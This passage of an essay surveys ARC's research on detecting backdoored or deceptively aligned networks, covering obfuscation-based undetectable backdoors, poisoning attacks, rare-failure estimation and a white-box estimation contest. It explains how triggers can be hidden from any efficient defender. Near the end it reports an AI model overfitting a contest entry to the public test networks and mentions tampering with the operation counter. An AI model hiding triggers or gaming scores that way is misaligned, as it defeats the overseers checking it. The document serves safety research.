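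For example, if trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is just under one in 10 billion, then a + b must be at least 34. The defender rejects any path of 17 questions or more. In the original tree, fewer than 1 percent of random inputs follow a path that long, because each of the at most 1,000 leaves at that depth receives less than one input in 100,000. At least 99 percent of the time, then, a is at most 16, so b is at least 18 and the defender catches the trigger.

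This is faster than any learning algorithm could be, since a learner has to examine many inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it uses information about how the function computed its answer.

However, the guarantee covers one input at a time. With these numbers, a system that handled a million inputs could raise more than 7,000 false alarms. The proof can lower the false-alarm rate to one in a million, but only against attackers whose ε is below one in 10^18. Errors can therefore still accumulate under the theorem, a problem that worst-case guarantees avoid in ordinary algorithms.

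More complicated functions may not reveal a trigger so easily. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input, although every gate in it receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no gate does anything unusual on the trigger. The formula can be rewritten in an equivalent form in which one part is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise, but the defender has to find that form. With 41 input bits, that part is active for only about one random input in a trillion.

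### Circuits that hide an exception

Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates, and they are essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues proved that, assuming certain cryptographic tools exist, circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable, which means the attacker can make the exception impossible to find in any reasonable time.

The main tool is an indistinguishability obfuscator, a fast program that rewrites a circuit without changing what it does. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no fast observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build an obfuscator whose security rests on well-studied assumptions.

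The attacker also needs a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random to anyone without the key. Puncturing the key produces a modified key that works on every input except one and does not help anyone guess the output for that input.

The proof compares three circuits, all of them obfuscated:

1. The original circuit contains the complete key.
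2. An intermediate circuit contains a key damaged at the trigger, with the correct answer for the trigger written in.
3. The backdoored circuit contains the same damaged key, with the wrong answer written in.

The original and intermediate circuits give the same output on every input, so the obfuscator makes them indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ in one hard-coded bit, and someone with only the damaged key cannot tell whether that bit is correct. A fast defender therefore can't distinguish the original circuit from the backdoored one, so its chance of winning is only negligibly better than one half.

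The two functions disagree on one input out of 2^n, so a defender with unlimited time could win almost every round by voting, and the problem is hard only because computation is limited.

This theorem comes close to the simple hard case that Christiano hoped failed searches for an algorithm would produce. It applies to every fast defence for general circuits. It also suggests what a successful method would need, since a defender with the complete key could compute the correct answer for the trigger and see that the circuit gives the wrong one. Hilton suggested that watching a model during training might help in a similar way.

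### What the theorems imply for trained networks

Given the negative theorem, we should not expect any fast method to recognise triggers in every possible network. The theorem does not show that trained networks hide triggers this well. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network's workings could be hidden in a looser sense. Researchers still struggle to explain what most networks are doing. A practical defence might rely on some property that trained networks have and obfuscated circuits lack, much as the simplex method succeeds on the problems that arise in industry.

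The positive theorem about voting offers only limited reassurance about deceptive models. Voting works because small random samples usually miss a random trigger, so the new functions resemble the original. A deceptive model's trigger isn't random, because it depends on the model's reasoning about whether training is over. The new models might also become deceptive for the same reasons the first one did. All 25 could then agree with the first model on the trigger, and the defender would accept.

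Christiano and colleagues recognised that their defence might be exploiting this flaw in the analogy. They also analysed a defender that samples functions close to the one it received, instead of learning new ones from scratch. They found this more promising for real models, partly because it should need less computation. But ARC warned that other ways of favouring "normal" functions could also favour deception, if planning towards a goal is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

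The analogy is therefore weakest at the rule that makes defence possible. Mechanistic defences may depend less on that rule. If a detector could recognise the calculation a model uses to determine that training is over, how the trigger arose would matter little. Christiano and colleagues had few examples of such defences and called for more research on them.

ARC also proposed variants of the game. The attacker might choose the trigger, as long as it met a condition that took a lot of computation to check, or might have limited computing power. The defender might see a record of the attacker's computation. The winner could differ between variants. The definitions make clear who wins a particular game, but researchers still have to judge informally which game resembles deceptive alignment.

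### Other defences and other attackers

A defender can sometimes correct a backdoored model without finding the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed how to do this when the true labels have enough mathematical structure. The basic idea is easiest to see when the true answers follow an exact linear rule g on strings of bits, with addition done bit by bit. For any input x and any random string r,

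g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r).

The defender runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these inputs is random on its own, even if an attacker chose x. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, the corrected answer is wrong at most 2 percent of the time, and repeating the procedure with fresh random strings and taking a majority vote reduces the error further. This method replaces the assumption about the trigger with an assumption about the task's structure. Few of the tasks people give language models are likely to have this structure.

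In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) strengthened earlier attacks by extending undetectable backdoors to a restricted class of deep networks. Their honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even someone with unlimited computing time could hardly tell which kind they had received. The networks need a fixed random first layer, and the later layers may stretch or shrink differences only by limited amounts. The backdoor makes two different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, which is a narrower power than making a model pursue different aims. Bogdanov and his colleagues consider constructions based on indistinguishability obfuscation far from practical.

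An attacker who can only supply training data is in a much weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who control the labels of training examples but cannot edit weights or tamper with random numbers. If training on those examples installs a rule for recognising triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover it. Attackers can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn, so the obstacle from obfuscation does not arise.

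Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On this rule, the attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50 percent accuracy, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

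Ordinary training resembles Kaneko's attacker more than ARC's, because nobody writes a chosen function directly into the weights. But the proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later operates, and that the defender has labelled examples of triggers. Developers worried about deceptive alignment would probably have no such examples, because a model that waited until after training to misbehave would not have produced any.

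## Estimating a network's failures from its weights

A developer who has no examples of a model misbehaving could still try to calculate from its weights how often it would misbehave. ARC has worked towards such a calculation since 2022. Random tests seldom find rare failures, so ARC wants to estimate their probability from the weights and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. By 2026 ARC could beat random testing on some networks, but these were untrained networks with random weights.

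### Arguments short of proof

ARC started from heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving the answer. Many assume that two things are independent until someone finds a connection. One such argument concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If whether n is prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime for about 1 in every 190 values of n. This chance falls so slowly as the numbers grow that the argument predicts infinitely many twin primes. Most mathematicians believe this, though nobody has proved it.

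The same argument wrongly implies that n and n + 1 are both prime for infinitely many n. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. A heuristic estimate can therefore be badly wrong until someone supplies a missing fact. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether a general procedure could make such estimates and revise them when given new arguments.

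In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu described the hope that such a procedure would lead to a mathematical definition of a "mechanistic anomaly", a case in which a network produces a normal-looking result for an abnormal reason. In the SmartVault, an example might be footage that shows a diamond because someone has hacked the camera.

ARC also believes that surprising facts have reasons, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. Mike Winer, a physicist at ARC, gives the example of a circuit built from random reversible gates. On N bits, such a circuit should act roughly like a random shuffle of the 2^N possible strings, so the chance that it leaves every string unchanged is about 1 in (2^N)!. With four bits, that is about 1 in 21 trillion. Anyone who found a circuit that did this would look for a reason, perhaps that its second half undoes its first. ARC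 likewise expects that if a neural network does something very unlikely according to a simple heuristic calculation, some structure in its weights will explain it.

In 2024 Hilton and a colleague applied some of these ideas to small trained language models. They estimated the probability that a model would produce a particular word that it almost never produces. Some of their methods searched for inputs that made the word more likely, then adjusted the estimate to account for the search. Others fitted a simple distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated from it. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and searching did better, but a search can still miss a well-hidden trigger. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights, as the talk *Low probability estimation* describes.

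### Matching random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, a "mechanistic" estimator could predict a network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that behaviour nobody has checked resembles behaviour that someone has. He illustrates it with the Liouville function, which is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and the values add up to 40:

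- Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it gives 40/1,000 = 0.04.
- A mechanistic estimator presumes that the values are +1 half the time and that one value reveals nothing about another. The unchecked numbers then contribute zero on average, so it gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

The mechanistic answer is better here. If the values were fair coin tosses, the total of 1,000 of them would be at least 40 away from zero about a fifth of the time. Mathematicians have also proved that the function's average tends to zero as the range grows.

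The same rule can give absurd answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a network that returns 1 on the first 100 inputs someone tries. A sampler estimates that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from zero gives 100/2^n, where n is the number of bits in an input, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. If the network always returns 1, the sampler is right. ARC replies that a short explanation must then exist, and that the estimator will give the right answer once it has that explanation. ARC accepts this inconvenience because a deceptive model behaves differently on inputs that nobody has checked.

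The principle can be stated more exactly. Let M be a network with weights θ that takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. Let π be an explanation of the network's structure, at most a constant number of times as long as θ. Then every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every θ, some π exists for which, at every error level ε:

- G takes no longer than on the order of 1/ε² runs of the network.
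- Averaged over random contexts, G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output over x.
- G is mechanistic.

Sampling achieves the same time and error. With ε at 0.01, for example, G is allowed to take about as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 random outputs. The context prevents π from simply containing the answer, because a short explanation has no room for the answers to enough different questions.

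*Competing with sampling* uses a circuit with 100 input bits to show what an explanation should contain. The circuit's average output is 0.49, although a simple argument gives 0.5. Suppose only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter but leave out the 49 percent figure, which is a coincidence. The estimator can compute that figure by checking all 1,024 combinations, while detecting the discrepancy by sampling takes about 10,000 runs.

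Knowledge of structure matters most for rare events. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent warning signs appear together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about 3 million are enough to measure the three signs separately.

That estimate depends on the signs being independent. If a single hidden condition in the model produced all three, the true probability could be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. A deceptive model might well contain such a condition, so an explanation that omitted it would be dangerous.

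### Following averages through the layers

ARC's strongest results concern multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and applies an activation function to the sum, often ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes networks with randomly chosen weights and estimates each one's average output over normally distributed inputs.

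The calculation is exact for a single neuron and doesn't require running it on any inputs. Suppose the neuron has two independent, normally distributed inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its weights are 3 and 4. The weighted sum is normal with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. After ReLU, its average is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

The next layer is harder, because the values it receives are no longer normal or independent. Wu and colleagues therefore pass a statistical summary from layer to layer, made up of quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. The method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

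1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow from their distribution.
2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the sums in the next layer.
3. Approximate the activation function by a series of polynomials, and use the series to estimate the cumulants of the neurons' outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, then report the estimated means.

For networks of fixed depth and large width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where K is the highest order the researchers choose to track. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the fastest version of their method takes time proportional to n/ε², so in theory it is faster by a factor of n, apart from constants. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a target error that is small for the network's width. Wu and colleagues believe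 they could extend the proof to other activation functions.

They tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using five random sets of weights and about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, the error was usually 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Counting operations also overstates the method's advantage somewhat, because the existing code spends most of its running time on minor steps that account for few of the operations.

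Depth is a problem because each layer's estimates depend on the approximations made in earlier layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows no faster than (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. If the real error grows that fast, going from 8 layers to 32 with K = 3 would multiply it by 64. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit. The method builds an estimate for the whole network from estimates for its layers, but the errors add up, so it lacks the main advantage of combining worst-case guarantees.

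The work also gives some support to the claim that researchers can make progress on paper. The error analysis led the researchers to two corrections, one for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When they removed these corrections as a test, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, which the theory had predicted. However, they were doing ordinary mathematics on an exactly defined problem and used none of the failure stories that ARC used in 2021.

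For rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it returned 1 when a neuron's sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. Their method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. At a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30 percent. Drawing 5,695 samples would produce no such event 99 percent of the time, and a single event would make the estimate a hundred times too high. The method was more accurate than all the alternatives until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million.

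This result is the closest to ARC's purpose, because the method estimates how often an event occurs without any observed examples of it. But the event is a random network crossing a threshold. The network had not been trained to behave well under observation, and the researchers knew the exact distribution of its inputs.

### Networks that have learned something

Developers could use such estimates in training by adjusting the weights to lower the estimated loss. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

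ARC had already met this difficulty in 2025, when it studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights were trained. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work in the worst case, because the method discards higher-order cumulants and training could make those the largest. ARC proposed to supply the missing information as an explanation, or "advice", made up of tables of coefficients that describe the trained function. It believed it could build these tables during training but had not yet found an efficient way to calculate the average output from them.

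For trained networks in general, ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that runs alongside it, takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and produces the advice. The estimator's error, averaged over the random choices made in training, then has to match that of sampling. If E took as long as T, it would double the computation needed for training. ARC considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe, but it is much more than the 1 percent overhead at the low end of Christiano's 2021 range.

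ARC wants to watch training because obfuscation could hide how a finished network works. Winer suggests that whenever the model learns a fact, the explaining algorithm should add the same fact to the advice. If the model later used chemistry unknown to humans in a harmful plan, the estimator would have that chemistry in its advice too.

ARC's ambition is still partly worst-case, because the main principle covers every possible θ and "train and explain" covers every training algorithm. But the main principle lets each network have its own explanation and averages over contexts, and "train and explain" also averages over the randomness in training. This last average resembles the one in randomised quicksort, since the developer supplies the randomness. The theorem about multilayer perceptrons moves further from the worst case by averaging over all the weights, and it uses no advice. An outside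 survey of the field, in its entry *Heuristic explanations*, lists the agenda's target as the worst case, which describes the ambition better than the results.

Winer describes the remaining task as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. A trained network is extremely unusual among networks with random weights, but it may be typical of some narrower distribution. The advice would specify that distribution, and methods designed for typical networks might then work.

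His example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights. This program describes the network completely, but it is hardly usable because running it means repeating all of the training. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

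He doesn't claim that this works. He calls many of the ideas half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks good toy examples would be a big win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He was speaking for himself, not ARC, but he had helped produce its best results.

Two other parts of the plan have had little attention, one of which is the use of real data. No analysis of a network's weights can reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so someone has to measure it. Winer thinks measuring it is consistent with the ban on trusting samples, because training may have shaped the network to fool people but nothing has shaped the world to do so, unless someone has poisoned the data. ARC now sees the use of real data as a set of well-defined technical questions but has spent very little time on them.

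The other question is what the estimate should measure. An estimate of how often a catastrophe detector raises an alarm is only as good as the detector, and building a reliable detector is the ELK problem. ARC's intended answer was to detect mechanistic anomalies. Winer reports that this work is mostly on hold. He says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that he could not begin to explain how it would work, though some of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has therefore made its clearest progress on estimating rare failures, and much less on recognising failures that humans can't see.

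### Objections from a former insider

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans, as he explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. His greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appeared together in its training data. Anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact, since the alternative is to explain American history. But if brute facts are allowed, the model's good behaviour in tests could also be accepted as one, and that would be useless for detecting deception.

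Matolcsi also worried that an algorithm searching for good explanations might waste effort on ones the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The algorithm might work out gravity and run out of computation before it found anything dangerous. ARC would need a way to direct the search, and he saw no plan for one.

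Explanations in terms of goals raised a third difficulty. People explain why a shop has food by saying that competent staff want to keep the shelves full. The corresponding explanation for the SmartVault, that a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond, is true whether the AI protects the diamond or hacks the camera. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would distinguish useful explanations of this kind from empty ones.

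An ARC researcher first replied that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would be valuable even without an answer to the question of brute facts. After more discussion, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, since any realistic system learns from real data. The researcher still thought the question would be easier to answer once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC gave firmer answers, described as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". ARC no longer accepts facts about computation without an explanation. In chess, for example, it had considered treating the value of a queen as a regularity that needed no explanation. It now says an estimator should be able to derive from the rules and the network how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning, and do so more accurately than playing out games would for the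 same effort. ARC still accepts unexplained facts about the outside world, but prefers the simplest set of them. A fact like "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves well" would not qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

The same researcher no longer thinks ARC has to decide which behaviour deserves an explanation. A network with a trillion parameters should have a single explanation of about that size, built up during training, which helps the estimator answer any typical question about the network. The explanation omits unimportant details, which the estimator works out when someone asks, getting more of them right with more computation. The researcher also agreed that ARC's methods can't guarantee the safety of an AI built by another AI.

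These replies remove some of the vagueness that Matolcsi complained about by setting a stricter requirement, that an explanation cover everything a network has learned. The researcher acknowledged that this moves the difficulty to the earlier steps of the plan. But it also makes failure easier to see, because if ARC can't explain a small network trained on a purely mathematical task, it can't attribute the failure to the messiness of the world.

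Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, conceded in the discussion of his post *Returning to ARC* that ARC's methods do not yet work even for the simplest trained networks. He said it would be a huge milestone to explain the networks in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

Christiano separates the agenda into two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that the failure will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

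That forecast is sharper than ARC's for 2022 because it concerns a specific technical claim. It also seems more modest than Christiano's earlier estimate of even odds that ELK has a solution, though that estimate didn't cover whether ARC would find one in time. He now presents the work mainly as a backup in case more ordinary methods fail.

### Giving the problem to other people and to AI

A clear criterion for success should let people work on a problem without sharing the whole outlook of those who posed it. ARC's earlier agenda did badly by this standard. Matolcsi volunteered to write up ARC's plans soon after he arrived, but after more than a year he still couldn't describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu.

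Winer says the matching sampling principle is well suited to "parcelling out to academics", who could each study the kind of function they know best. One might extend the results to transformers, the networks behind most language models, while another works on Turing machines or a problem from condensed matter physics. He says the questions about real data still require too much background to hand over.

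The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers can more safely hand over research to AI systems when people know how to evaluate the results, and that conceptual work on alignment is harder to evaluate than experiments or work with a numerical score. Researchers can score an estimator for random networks this way, but nobody has a numerical score for whether an explanation would reveal deception.

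The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up a public contest to test how much progress could come from improving a score. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to improve on ARC's methods for random networks and encouraged them to use language models as much as they liked. ARC thought it could now make progress on some of its core problems this way, and it wanted to be ready for AI systems that are good at improving a well-defined number. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, compares each entry's estimates with averages from a very large number of samples and limits how much computation an entry may use.

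The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers, a depth at which ARC's own methods had begun to struggle. The next round used networks with 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), and allowed enough computation for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. That round and the final round together offered more than $150,000 in prizes.

Judging these entries takes much less discretion than judging the ELK proposals did, because anyone can compute the error. But the score doesn't measure whether the estimator is mechanistic, which the principle also requires, so an entry can win by clever sampling and contribute nothing to ARC's plan. ARC expects mechanistic methods to win, and it also offers separate prizes for the best algorithmic ideas, which it awards at its own discretion. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution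 prize guidelines* state that ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models.

Competition also gives people a reason to keep their methods secret. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. ARC may not learn why these entries work.

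One contestant reported that language models did almost all the work on an entry, including coming up with ideas and running experiments. When the score suddenly improved, a second model investigated and found that the first, GPT-5.5, had fitted the entry to the public test networks. The contestant added safeguards and continued. ARC had warned that contestants could also cheat by tampering with the code that counts operations. A numerical score therefore makes research easier to delegate to an AI system only if someone checks how the system achieved it.

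The resulting entry was an improved sampler, not a mechanistic estimator. Its log, written by another AI system, lists 69 abandoned ideas, including cumulant-based methods, whose error at 32 layers was at least 17 times the sampler's. The log includes a warning not to trust its figures without recalculating them, and one entry can't show what the best mechanistic method would achieve. If the figures are correct, though, they agree with ARC's finding that its methods break down in deep networks.

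This contestant describes AI systems doing research on the problem, but does not report that they solved any part of it that ARC had been unable to solve. Christiano writes that ARC's researchers already use AI extensively and that he wants to automate the work as fast as possible, but he names no theorem or algorithm that an AI system discovered. The contest may still produce one. When AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) appeared, the organisers were still re-evaluating first-phase entries, and the second phase was due to close on 17 October 2026.
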